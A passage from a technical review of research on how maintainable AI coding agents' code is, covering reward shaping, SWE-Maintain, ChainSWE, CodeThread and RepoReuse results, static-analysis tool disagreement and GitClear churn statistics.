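The database patch would earn about 0.09, compared with 0.58 if the reward were simply the share of tests passed.

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) applies a similar idea within a single attempt. An annotator marks which results each action confirms, invalidates or repairs. The model gets credit for individual actions, so independent work keeps its value even if another part of the attempt fails.

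Li and colleagues tested their reward on two Qwen models that they had already trained to imitate successful attempts. With this reward, the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model went from solving 9.0% of WEAVE's test tasks to 12.7%. It reached 10.7% when rewarded for the share of tests passed and 9.7% when rewarded only for complete solutions. The larger model gained 4.3 percentage points with the new reward. The gains extended to SWE-bench Verified, where the smaller model improved by 3.2 points and the larger by 4.2.

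The advantage over the simpler reward is small, about six of the 300 tasks for the smaller model. Ordering the training tasks from simple to complex accounted for about one percentage point of the result, and it is unclear whether training with the other rewards used the same ordering. But the advantage appears for both models, and also on SWE-bench Verified.

The regression penalty had a clearer effect. Without it, the regression rate in the smaller model's runs rose from 1.8% to 4.7%, but the share of solved tasks fell by only 0.3 points, so the effect is easy to miss from the solve rate alone.

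The reward does not depend on later changes. Graph Credit relates each part of a task to its prerequisites, and every term comes from tests on the same finished patch. Patches A and B from the shop example would earn the same reward, so training on it would not directly teach a model to prefer B.

To reward B, training would have to follow each patch with another request and give the patch some of the credit if that request succeeds. A chain like the Lua task could provide this if training used the average result over all steps. But an agent could also raise that average by making fewer mistakes at each step, so the reward would still mix correctness with maintainability. Li and colleagues used 51,200 attempts to train each model, and adding even one later change per attempt would double the number of runs.

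## SWE-Maintain: the same task on the agent's code and on the developers' code

SWE-Maintain gives an agent the same task twice, once on code that contains the developers' earlier changes and once on code that contains the agent's own. SWE-Milestone also compared the two kinds of history, but its scores combined the effect of errors that agents had left behind with the effect of code that was merely awkward to extend. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Maintain to separate these two effects.

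### Building an episode

An episode is a sequence of three real changes to one Python project, in their original order. Pan and colleagues took 100 episodes from 50 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars, recent activity and no more than 150,000 lines of Python. They turned each commit message and any linked discussion into an instruction, and the median instruction is 24 words long. For 192 of the 300 changes, the hidden tests are the developers' own. The other 108 had no usable tests, so the researchers wrote tests from the instruction without looking at the developers' patch.

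The tests in an episode must also be compatible with one another. Suppose the shop's developers first add Norwegian tax and later decide to show all prices without tax. A test from the first change could then fail for anybody who makes the second change correctly. To rule this out, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' three patches in order and, after each one, ran the tests for every change so far. They kept an episode only if all these tests passed, except those for behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. If an earlier test fails during an agent's run, the cause should therefore be something the agent did or failed to do.

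The three changes need not be consecutive in the project's history. For 139 of the 200 second and third tasks, the researchers left out 1 to 316 intervening commits, so even the "developer history" is a shortened version of what happened.

### Two runs of every later task

The two runs of a task differ only in the code they start from:

```
Task 2   developer history: original code + developers' change 1
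         own history:       original code + agent's change 1

Task 3   developer history: original code + developers' changes 1 and 2
         own history:       original code + agent's changes 1 and 2
```

Both runs use the same task, instruction, model, harness, limits and hidden tests. Each task starts in a new session, so the agent remembers nothing from earlier tasks. The average difference between the runs therefore reflects the inherited code, plus some luck, because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

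Both runs start the first task from identical code, so history cannot cause a difference there. Agents still solved it 1.8 percentage points more often in the own-history runs (95% interval 0.0 to 3.7), so a gap of about two points can arise by chance.

### Results over 1,996 pairs

Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All ten combinations solved fewer later tasks when building on their own earlier code than when building on the developers' code. The average drop was 5.6 points (interval 4.1 to 7.2), and it grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

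The loss was 14.0 points when success also required all earlier tests to pass. By that standard, agents succeeded only when starting from the developers' code in 346 pairs, and only when starting from their own code in 66. The table splits the pairs by the state of the agent's own earlier code.

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | All tests pass, developer history | All tests pass, own history | Difference (95% interval) |
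|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | -5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% | -14.0 (-16.1 to -11.9) |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | -7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% | -21.9 (-24.5 to -19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | -1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (-0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes them, next task still open | 619 | -1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (-0.5 to +6.1) |

An agent sometimes does part of a later task in advance, which would make the results on its own code look better than they should. For the last row, Pan and colleagues therefore removed 10 pairs in which the next task was already solved and 18 that they could not check. This hardly changed the result.

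In 68% of pairs, the agent's inherited code already failed an earlier test. Most of this comes from ordinary failures on single tasks, not from errors compounding across tasks. The agents failed about 57% of the first tasks, so about 57% of second tasks began on failing code, rising to about 78% of third tasks.

Only 1.9% of the tasks that began on failing code ended with every test passing, but nobody had asked the agents to repair the old errors, and they could not see the tests that would have revealed them. In most real projects, developers add tests to the repository along with the change, so the next agent could run them. Part of the 21.9-point gap also comes from the definition of success, which counts the old failure against the new task. The 7.6-point loss avoids this problem because it is measured on the new task alone.

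Agents also broke earlier tests when they started from the developers' code. The published rates imply that they solved about 46% of the later tasks, but only 33.6% with all earlier tests still passing. About a quarter of the changes that solved the new task therefore broke earlier behaviour. In BOBA-Bench, about 2.5% of requests led to regressions. The short instructions may partly explain the damage, since they do not mention what earlier changes established.

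#### ChainSWE's larger gap

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) had already tested agents on the same bug fixes starting from the developers' code and from the agents' own, using seven models and 100 chains of mostly three bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when starting from the developers' code and 36.5% when starting from their own. On the first bug, where the code is identical, GPT-5.5 did about equally well in both settings (61.2% and 62.5%). On the third, it fixed 75.9% from the developers' code and 28.2% from its own. Pan and colleagues are therefore unfair to ChainSWE when they write that sequential benchmarks like it cannot separate the difficulty of a later task from the effect of the code the agent inherited.

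The overall gap of 22 points is larger than SWE-Maintain's 14.0, probably in part because of how Jin and colleagues selected their chains of bugs. They linked bugs whose fixes changed some of the same code, and kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from the developers' code.

Some of the later tests also depend on changes that the developers made but the agent was never asked to make. In one chain, the developers' first patch changed five files. The agent changed only the two that the issue named, and a later test failed because the other changes were missing. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could not have inferred some of these requirements.

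They also did not check whether agents did any better on their own history when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. SWE-Maintain adds this comparison.

### How one mistake was copied into the next change

A case from python-unidiff, a library that reads patches, shows how an inherited failure can spoil a new task. The first task was to add a function, `from_string`, that reads a patch from a string. The rest of the library expects to read from an open file, one line at a time.

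```
# Developers: make the text behave like an open file
return cls(StringIO(data))

# Agent: split the text into a list of lines
return cls(diff.splitlines())
```

Reading from a file keeps the line break at the end of each line, while `splitlines()` drops it, so the agent's version failed the hidden tests even though the two versions look interchangeable. The agent, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, never saw those tests and moved on.

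The second task was to let the main class, `PatchSet`, accept text directly. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read its earlier function, copied the line-splitting into `PatchSet`, and failed for the same reason as before.

The agent failed because it used its own earlier code as a model for how the library handles text. A maintainer might easily do the same, since following the style of the surrounding code is usually good practice. The agent could still have written the new code correctly without fixing the broken old function.

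### Why Pan and colleagues blame failing tests

Pan and colleagues reason that if agents wrote code that was hard to build on, the disadvantage of starting from that code should remain even when it passes all earlier tests. It doesn't, so they conclude that the disadvantage comes mainly from tests left failing. They advise teams to rerun the tests from earlier tasks after every change, and say teams don't need to review agents' code for style or structural drift to protect later maintenance.

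Much of the evidence supports them. By the table's figures, pairs that began on failing code account for about 92% of the lost tasks. The effect also does not depend on tests that require the developers' naming. In 38% of the cases with inherited failures, the code ran but gave wrong results, and the share of new tasks agents solved in those cases was still 4.4 points lower than when they started from the developers' code.

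In another 28% of those cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next task began without a feature that the developers' version had. This is a drawback of relying on the agent, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the code agents write.

Pan and colleagues also examined six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. None of them predicted when an agent would succeed from the developers' code but fail from its own. However, only 36 of the 619 pairs had such a failure, so the estimates are very uncertain. For the extra lines an agent had changed, the interval includes both a substantial increase and a substantial decrease in the risk of failure.

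The clearest pattern was that agents did better when their earlier change had touched the functions the next task needed. The odds of an agent succeeding from its own code history but not from the developers' were 2.2 times as high for each additional standard deviation of this overlap.

#### What could be hidden in the +2.7 points

The interval around +2.7 excludes a disadvantage of more than half a point, but it applies to the stricter measure, which also requires earlier tests to pass. For the new task alone, the estimate in the same group is -1.1, with an interval of -3.8 to +1.6. That interval includes a loss of three points, which would be more than half of the overall loss of 5.6.

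Another reason for caution is that agents did 1.8 points better in the own-history runs on the first task, even though the code was identical. This was probably luck, but if something systematic favoured those runs, it would also account for most of the +2.7.

The comparison also includes only the agents' better work, because code that fails a test goes into the other group. A careful agent is likely to write code that is both correct and well organised, while a hasty one may get both wrong. The effect of the hasty agent's poor structure then can't be separated from the effect of its errors. Correct code may still do no harm, as the comparison found, but this leaves open whether the structure of incorrect code adds to the damage. The group with correct code also had easier tasks, since agents starting from the developers' code passed all tests in 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% in the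 other group.

Pan and colleagues give an example of code that passed its tests but caused trouble later. The first task in parse-crontab, a library that calculates when scheduled jobs will next run, was to support Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined `xrange` once at the top of the file so any code in the file could use it, but the agent replaced only the calls the task exercised.

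Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. The third task concerned ranges of weekdays, and by then the file contained more code that used `xrange`. The agent solved the task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, eight of ten tests crashed because `xrange` was undefined. This is the same kind of debt as in patch A of the shop example, whose author fixed only the immediate cases.

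The additional code in this example, however, came from later developer commits, whereas under the evaluation's rules an agent's own history contains only the original code and the agent's changes. If the developers' commits were mixed in, the conflict is partly artificial, because in a live project, developers working on top of the agent's version would have seen the crash and not relied on `xrange`.

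### How far the result carries

The median project in SWE-Maintain has only 1,744 lines of Python in 14 files, so an agent can read all of it before making a change. Poor structure matters less in projects this small because the agent can easily find the code it needs to change. In the shop example, an agent that has read every file will see all three copies of the tax rule.

The changes are small too, with a median of 17 lines in a single file. If the agents' patches are about as long, the two an agent writes before the third task make up roughly 2% of a typical project, whereas agents in SlopCodeBench write the whole program. Technical debt can also do harm only when later work involves the affected code, and 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain have no functional connection to earlier ones.

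Technical debt also has little chance to build up over only two earlier changes, although structural erosion barely predicted failure even over the longer sequences in SlopCodeBench. Zeng and colleagues' Multi-step SWE includes tasks where a database's indexes depend on a storage layer from the first step, so a bad early decision could matter far more there than in three small patches.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) partly answer the objection about size in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, a controlled experiment on larger projects. They made six pairs of repositories with about 26,000 to 137,000 lines each. The two versions in a pair behave alike, but one breaks far more of the rules in SonarQube, a program that checks code for quality problems. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so their employer has an interest in the result.

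Agents made some of the pairs by degrading clean code and others by cleaning up messy code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made almost no difference to the pass rate. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' conclusion, on much larger projects.

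On the cleaner code, the agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The token reduction came from tasks that involved several modules, where input tokens fell by 10.7%. On tasks centred on one very complex piece of code, the cleanup didn't reduce input tokens, because it had spread the same logic over more functions.

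Results varied a lot between tasks. Of the 27 tasks left after excluding six simple controls, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version in 16 and more in 11. Pass rates were high, so any effect on success would be hard to detect, though harder tasks might show one. In SWE-Maintain, agents that succeeded from both histories used about 3% more tokens on their own code than on the developers', a difference that could be due to chance.

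The choice of models also limits the result. GPT-5.6 Luna is the cheapest of three versions, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), and Sol is the most powerful. A stronger model would presumably fail fewer first tasks and leave fewer failing tests behind, which would reduce the disadvantage that Pan and colleagues measured. Any disadvantage from awkward code would then make up a larger share of what remained.

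The next maintainer in SWE-Maintain is always the same agent, so Pan and colleagues did not test whether a different agent or a person would find the code as easy to work on.

### Agent code that passes every existing test

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, by Shaswat Patel, Betty Li Hou and colleagues at New York University and Carnegie Mellon, describes a stricter test of the same idea. The agent's earlier code must pass every existing test before the next task begins, so tests that were already failing cannot explain a difference in results.

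The method, called CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

1. Software deletes the bodies of some functions from the project but keeps their names and parameters. A language model writes a description of what the functions did, and the agent writes them again.
2. If the project's existing tests pass, the agent gets the original benchmark issue to solve on top of its own functions. It also attempts the same issue on the original human code.

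The agent's version must also still fail the tests for the issue, or there would be nothing left to solve. Patel and colleagues applied this to SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks, which together cover ten programming languages. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, with one run per condition.

When all models are compared on the same tasks, they solved fewer issues on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, more in three, and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The most striking exception was a gain of 6.2 points for Claude, which is a difference of one task out of 16. Averaged over the models, the drop was largest for refactoring tasks (8.2 points) and smallest for bug fixes (4.1).

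The full published counts add up to 1,362 solved issues on human code and 1,231 on agent code, over roughly 2,560 pairs, a drop of about five percentage points. The margin of error would be a little under two points if the pairs were independent, but it is somewhat larger because the four models attempted many of the same issues.

#### Small differences in behaviour

In 454 pairs, only one of the two versions led to success, and in 64.3% of those pairs it was the human version. Patel and colleagues found that the complexity and length of the agent's first-step code did not predict which version would succeed. When the agent's version checked its input or handled errors differently from the human version, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

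In one TypeScript project, the agent's rewritten code sometimes disabled a menu option, which the developers' code never did. Clicking the disabled option no longer opened a dialog box. While solving the next issue, the agent added a new option and disabled it in the same way, so all nine tests for the new work failed because the dialog never appeared. As in python-unidiff, the agent had copied its own mistake into the next change, but here the existing tests had all passed after the first mistake.

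Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 pairs in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's first-step code behaved differently from the developers'. The difference remained after the second change in 86% of the pairs, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 54 (20.6%).

That share may understate its importance, because many of the 262 failures were probably due to chance. The agent's version did better in about 160 of the pairs with different outcomes, so the human version could have done better in a similar number by chance. That leaves an excess of about 130 to explain, and the 54 traced cases could account for a good part of it. However, a language model made these attributions, and humans checked only its earlier labels for the type of difference, confirming 48 out of 50 on the distinction that mattered.

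### Where the two studies agree and disagree

Both teams found that agents succeed less often on their own earlier code than on the developers' code, by about five points on average, and that static measures of the agents' code don't explain the difference. What the inherited code does seems to affect the next agent's success more than how tidy it is.

Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage for code that passes its tests, whereas Patel and colleagues found one of about five points. The intervals around the two estimates don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

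Differences in design could produce the gap. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites functions that the next issue generally seems to involve, while many later tasks in SWE-Maintain never touch the agent's earlier work. CodeThread also uses larger projects and more refactoring tasks, whereas SWE-Maintain excludes pure refactorings. In these respects, CodeThread is more likely to reveal existing debt.

Other features of CodeThread may exaggerate the disadvantage. The human functions had accumulated details over the years, and the agent had to recreate the functions from a description that may have left out some of those details. Patel and colleagues also had to discard any rewrite that already solved the next issue, which probably removed some of the agents' best code. For GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, only about half of the original tasks reached the second step.

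Training data could also favour the developers' code, because a model that saw a project's real fix during training can more easily apply that fix to the code it was written for. Pan and colleagues raise this concern about the developer history they use, and it seems more serious for CodeThread, which relies on widely used benchmarks.

The two kinds of failure also become detectable at different times. Most of the harm to later tasks in SWE-Maintain comes from changes that failed their own tests when the agent made them. A single-task benchmark would have recorded those failures, but not their effect on the next task. The disabled menu option passed every test that existed at the time, and only the next change exposed it. It is therefore a better example of a delayed maintainability signal, although its cause was an error in behaviour rather than the poor structure usually associated with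 technical debt.

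## Duplication and static debt in histories built by agents

The disabled menu option was an error in behaviour. Duplicated code is closer to what programmers usually mean by technical debt, because every copy can work correctly until somebody has to change the logic. Two studies from September 2026 look for debt that passing tests do not reveal. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, check whether agents reuse existing functions or write the same logic again. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, which has no results yet, is a plan to have agents redo historical changes from real projects and compare the resulting debt with what the human developers left.

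### How RepoReuse reveals its requirements

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, RepoReuse, has 75 tasks from five Python libraries, including the statistical charting library seaborn. Each task has five steps, and each step asks for one new file with three functions. The agent starts every step in a new session, with its earlier files in the repository, and never learns whether those files passed the hidden tests.

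GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks. For each step, it traced calls between the library's internal functions, collected a few related ones, and wrote a reference solution that uses them. From the second step on, the reference solution also uses functions from earlier steps. On average, it calls 1.9 library functions and 2.4 functions from earlier steps. These are the targets, the functions that the agent should reuse too.

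The requirement describes the desired behaviour without naming the library targets, so the agent has to find them by reading the code. The agent does get a list of its own earlier functions, with their names, parameters, return values and behaviour, and a note encouraging it to reuse them.

### Reused or written again

Software parses the agent's new file to measure the reuse rate, which is the share of targets that the file calls. An agent that doesn't call a target may have solved the problem in a different way, so Ma and colleagues use a stricter rule for duplication. They count a target as re-implemented if the file doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target calls. The rule ignores Python's built-in functions and skips targets that call fewer than three other functions.

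Suppose the shop has a function `invoice_total` that calls five others, to look up the tax rate, convert the currency, apply a discount, add shipping and round the result. A new file that calls four of the five but not `invoice_total` itself counts as a re-implementation. The rule would miss patch A, because the pasted tax lines don't call any functions. It could also flag code that uses the same helpers for another purpose.

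Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses, for 3,000 steps in total. At the second step, agents reused on average 83.9% of the target functions they had written themselves, and at the fifth they reused 69.1%. The share of tasks with at least one re-implementation rose from 13.8% after the first step to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed. The table gives the results for OpenCode, one of the two harnesses.

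| Model | Own functions reused, step 2 | Own functions reused, step 5 | Tasks with a re-implementation by step 5 | Tests passed, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.6% | 83.6% | 25.3% | 91.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.1% | 69.5% | 50.7% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.1% | 65.3% | 52.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 82.9% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 71.9% |

Agents seem to have duplicated code at a fairly steady rate, and nobody removed the copies. The share of tasks with a re-implementation rose to 50.8%, but a task counts from its first re-implementation onwards, so the share cannot fall. If 13.8% of the tasks without a re-implementation gained one at every step, 52% would have one after five steps (1 − 0.862^5). Agents also had more to duplicate after the first step, when their own functions became targets.

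The fall in reuse is better evidence that something changes over a task. Agents weren't overlooking their earlier work. In every combination of model and harness, they opened at least 98.9% of the target functions they had written, although reading a single line counted as opening one. Reuse may fall because the list of earlier functions grows from three to twelve, which makes it harder to see which ones are useful.

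Agents read much less of the library's own code as they went on, opening 83.6% of the library targets at the first step and 35.4% at the fifth. Yet their reuse of these targets fell by only about three percentage points, probably because their own earlier files already contained examples of how to call them.

#### A list of functions works better than the full code

With Qwen 3.7 Plus, Ma and colleagues also varied what the agent was told about its earlier work. It reused 30.0% of its own target functions when told nothing, 67.8% when given the usual list of functions, and 29.2% when the prompt contained the full source code of its earlier files. Tests passed about equally often in all three settings (70 to 72%). The comparison somewhat favors the list, because only the list came with the note encouraging reuse. Even so, a short list of functions is easy to produce, and few other measures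 that researchers have tried against debt in agents' code have had so large an effect.

#### Two versions of the same calculation

At the fourth step of one seaborn task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote `center_within_groups`, a function that subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The fifth step required summaries of centred values by category, and the list of earlier functions included `center_within_groups`. The agent read the function's code but never called it, and wrote the grouping and centring again. Its file passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution.

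The agent may have had a reason not to reuse the old function. The fourth requirement had specified that it return rows as plain tuples, which would need converting back before they could be summarised. It is also unclear whether the 80% rule would count this case, because the old function groups rows with seaborn's `GroupBy` class and the published part of the new code does not.

### Which copies cost anything later

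RepoReuse can't measure how often somebody changes one copy of a piece of code and misses another, because agents aren't allowed to modify existing files and no step changes what an earlier function should do. The two versions of the centring code therefore stay as they were written, and stable pass rates are not evidence that the copies are harmless.

The ban on editing probably also causes some of the duplication. When an existing function almost fits, a developer can extend it or move the common part into a helper, but an agent in RepoReuse has to use the function as it is or write its own.

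Writing a new function may even be safer than reusing an old one. Agents passed every test in only 28 to 72% of steps, depending on the model and harness, so many of their earlier functions contained errors that a caller would inherit. But if the new version is right and the old one is wrong, the program now gives different results for the same input, like the shop's checkout and its e-mail.

In SlopCodeBench, which counts duplicated lines as part of verbosity, duplication was almost unrelated to whether the next step succeeded. But duplication might do harm only when a step changes the duplicated logic, and an average over all steps could hide this. RepoReuse could test for it with a sixth step that, for example, changes how missing values affect centring everywhere in the package. Agents that had reused the old function would need to edit one place, while the others would need to find and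 edit two.

RepoReuse also has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether developers would have reused more. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 617 pull requests by agents and humans in crewAI, a Python project. It used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar meaning get similar numbers even if their wording differs. A pull request's score is the highest similarity between any function it adds and any function that already existed. Agents averaged 0.29 and humans 0.15.

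Because the score uses the highest similarity, a pull request with ten new functions has more chances of a close match than one with a single function, which could explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues cite older research in which inconsistent updates to copies were a major source of defects, but they did not check whether the crewAI copies later caused defects. Code reuse in industry is also lower than it was before AI, according to a study of 623 million changes described by the trade site LeadDev.

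In a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests, reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, less hostile than comments on human ones. This shows only that reviewers didn't sound annoyed. They may have noticed the redundancy and thought it unimportant.

### Redoing a human project's history

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* would supply the human comparison on a much larger scale, but it has no results yet. It is a registered report, so reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect the results.

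The researchers plan to draw on SQuaD, a dataset of software projects with a candidate set of 628,000 issue tickets. An agent will write its own solutions to issues that developers resolved, and the researchers will measure both versions with the source code analysis tools SonarQube, CodeScene and Understand. The harness will always be OpenCode, but the model will vary, and the researchers will choose the models by benchmarking them first. They will use data from before 2021 so that the developers' solutions contain no AI-written code.

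The plan includes tests of whether the models differ from one another and whether they differ from the developers. It then extends the comparison over time, by estimating how fast each measure rises from one release to the next. The human trajectory consists of the values for the real releases. For the agent trajectory, the researchers add up the differences between the agent's and the developers' solutions and apply them to the human values. A simplified example with total complexity:

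```
Release                     1     2     3    Slope
Humans                    100   110   120       10
Agent's extra, in total     0     3     6
Agent trajectory          100   113   126       13
```

Each project gives one pair of slopes per measure, here 10 and 13. The researchers will test whether the pairs differ across projects and report the size of the difference, with a statistic such as Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by its spread. They expect steeper slopes for agents. As a further check, they plan to fit all releases together:

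```
measure = b0 + b1·release + b2·type + b3·(release × type) + project + error
```

`type` is 0 for the human trajectory and 1 for the agent's, and `project` gives each project its own starting level. The coefficient b3 is the extra rise per release under the agent, which is 3 in the example.

This design gives agents and developers the same tasks in the same projects. It avoids a problem in SlopCodeBench, where Orlanski and colleagues compared agents' feature-sized steps with human commits of any size. The new comparison is fair only among working solutions, because a patch that does half the job usually adds less complexity than a complete one. Public fixes from before 2021 are also likely to be in the models' training data, and an agent that has memorized the human fix will produce much the same debt.

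#### A trajectory that no agent builds

The agent trajectory is calculated and does not describe an actual codebase. If the agent's version of an issue adds three more points of complexity than the developers' version, the trajectory rises by three, whatever the agent did on earlier issues. The steeper slope is therefore the average difference per issue multiplied by the number of issues in a release. Because the method treats changes as independent, the slope cannot show that an agent's earlier shortcuts made its later work messier. The researchers acknowledge this and call the trajectory a first-order approximation.

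An agent working alone would probably have produced a different history. Many issues are reports of bugs in code that humans wrote. An agent that had written the project from the start would have avoided some of those bugs and introduced others, which its users would have reported instead. It might also have organised the program so that some requests were trivial and others hard.

SlopCodeBench gives agents far more freedom over structure than RepoReuse, where every requirement fixes the file, the function names and the form of the return values. That freedom also has a drawback, since nobody can say what a human would have written at the same point. Measuring debt that builds on itself would require an agent to work through the issues on its own code, as in SWE-Maintain, but for whole releases. Even the simpler plan may be too expensive to carry out in full, and the researchers expect to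 use a sample of issues and projects.

### How far static analysers agree

The value of the slopes also depends on what the analysers measure. SonarQube calculates technical debt from estimates of how long each violation of its rules would take to fix. The title of a 2019 study states its main finding: *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes*. *Can Clean New Code reduce Technical Debt Density?* (2020) points out that the accuracy of any such tool is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of a program's true debt.

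Static analysis tools differ widely in what they flag and in how often their warnings are correct. In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) ran six tools on 47 Java projects and got 13.6 million warnings. By their count, fewer than 0.4% of the possible overlaps between two tools occurred. When they checked samples by hand, the share of warnings that pointed to a real problem ranged from 18% to 86%, depending on the tool.

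The overlap is low partly because the tools check for different things. About two thirds of the warnings from Checkstyle, which produced the most of the six, concerned indentation and tab characters, which most people would not call debt. But results also differ when tools are meant to measure the same thing. *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (Lefever, Cai and colleagues, 2021) reports that three tools gave lengths of 5,991, 6,301 and 13,533 lines for a Java file that has 7,631 lines, including blank ones.

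Lefever and colleagues also compared three tools' lists of the 20 most complex files in each of ten projects. The lists from Designite and a simple line counter shared 13.5 files on average, but only 2.9 once complexity was divided by file length. Much of the overlap was therefore due to file length.

A comparison of slopes can tolerate some of this error, because a tool that is wrong by the same amount for agents and humans still gets the difference right. But the errors may not be the same. SWE-CI's agents did better than the developers on Pylint and worse on the Maintainability Index, and Huang and colleagues found little difference in complexity in the same kind of data where redundancy differed most. On security, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and a matched human group, and found that agents' code was less likely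 to contain a security smell, such as a password written into the program (odds ratio 0.63). The planned study will sensibly look for trends that several measures share, but it may not find any.

Static measures of inherited code have also been poor predictors of trouble for the next agent. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, the length of the agent's next change was a better predictor. When an agent added more lines to agent code than to human code, the odds that it would succeed only on the human code were 1.88 times as high (interval 1.02 to 3.46).

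Lefever and colleagues also had more success with measures that use later changes. After they corrected for file length, only one measure was at least moderately correlated with how often a file changed in five or more of the ten projects. It counts modularity violations, which are pairs of files that keep changing together although neither depends on the other. Part of this correlation is built in, because files have to change often before they can change together often. But the measure was also correlated with the number of bug fixes in four projects. It fits the problem of duplication well, because the shop's three copies of the tax rule would count as a violation once people had changed them together for Norway, Switzerland and a few more countries.

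## Industry data on churn in AI-assisted code

Modularity violations take years of changes to appear. Firms more often track churn, which they can compute from a project's commits within weeks. Much of the published data comes from GitClear, a company that sells software for measuring programmers' work. Its reports cover hundreds of millions of changed lines and show clearly that industrial code changed while AI tools were spreading. They are weaker evidence that AI caused the change or that the rewritten code was bad.

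### How GitClear sorts changed lines

GitClear gives each changed line one of several labels, which Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, define as follows:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Added | A new line that isn't a small change to an existing one |
| Deleted | A removed line that nobody puts back for at least two weeks |
| Updated | An existing line with about three words or fewer changed |
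| Moved | A line cut from one place and pasted unchanged into another file or function |
| Copy/pasted | The same line added to several files or functions in one commit |
| Find/replaced | The same text replaced in at least three places |

GitClear would label the pasted tax lines in patch A as copied, because they arrive in one commit. If a developer pasted the second copy a month after the first, GitClear would count it as added. Moved lines are GitClear's closest proxy for refactoring, because developers often move code into a shared file so that other parts of the program can use it.

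Churn is a separate measure that overlaps with these labels. A line counts as churn if it is reverted or substantially revised within two weeks of being pushed to the repository. For example, a rewrite 9 days after the push counts, whoever makes it, but if the rewrite comes after 16 days, GitClear records only an update, or a deletion and an addition. GitClear also groups revised code by age, and puts the first rewrite under "less than two weeks" and the second under "less than one month".

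The two-week limit is a convention. Waydev's *Churn (%)*, which documents a rival product, sets the default at 21 days, so both rewrites would count. Churn rates from different vendors are therefore not comparable. GitClear's definition also doesn't require the line to have been merged, so it can include a developer's rewrites on a pull request before anyone else depends on the code.

### Trends by calendar year

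GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million lines changed between January 2020 and December 2024 in repositories belonging to Google, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. In *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, GitClear's chief executive, Harding (2026), describes all the company's earlier research as long-term correlation. That research compared years with little AI use to years with more, without measuring how much AI each developer used.

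Copied lines rose from 8.3% of changes to 12.3%, according to Maric (2026), in *The copilot paradox*. Moved lines fell below 10% in 2024, a drop of 44% in one year, as Bowley, in *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code*, notes, and for the first time developers copied more lines than they moved. GitClear's public summary mentions more churn but gives no percentage. The report before it and GitClear's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), a set of slides based on 116 million changes, do give percentages:

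| Share of changed lines | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2022 (slides) | 2025 (slides) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 25.0% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| Copy/pasted | 8.3% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Churned | 3.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The fall in moved code is the largest change and the hardest to dismiss, but it began early. The share dropped by more than four percentage points between 2021 and 2022, a period when, Harding and Kloster assumed, only 5 to 10% of developers used GitHub's Copilot.

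Copying increased, but part of the rise in its share comes from a drop in moved lines. All the labels add up to 100%, so when developers move fewer lines, the share of every other label goes up. With moved lines excluded from the total, copying rose from 12% to 18% between 2022 and 2025, an increase of about half, compared with about three quarters when they are included.

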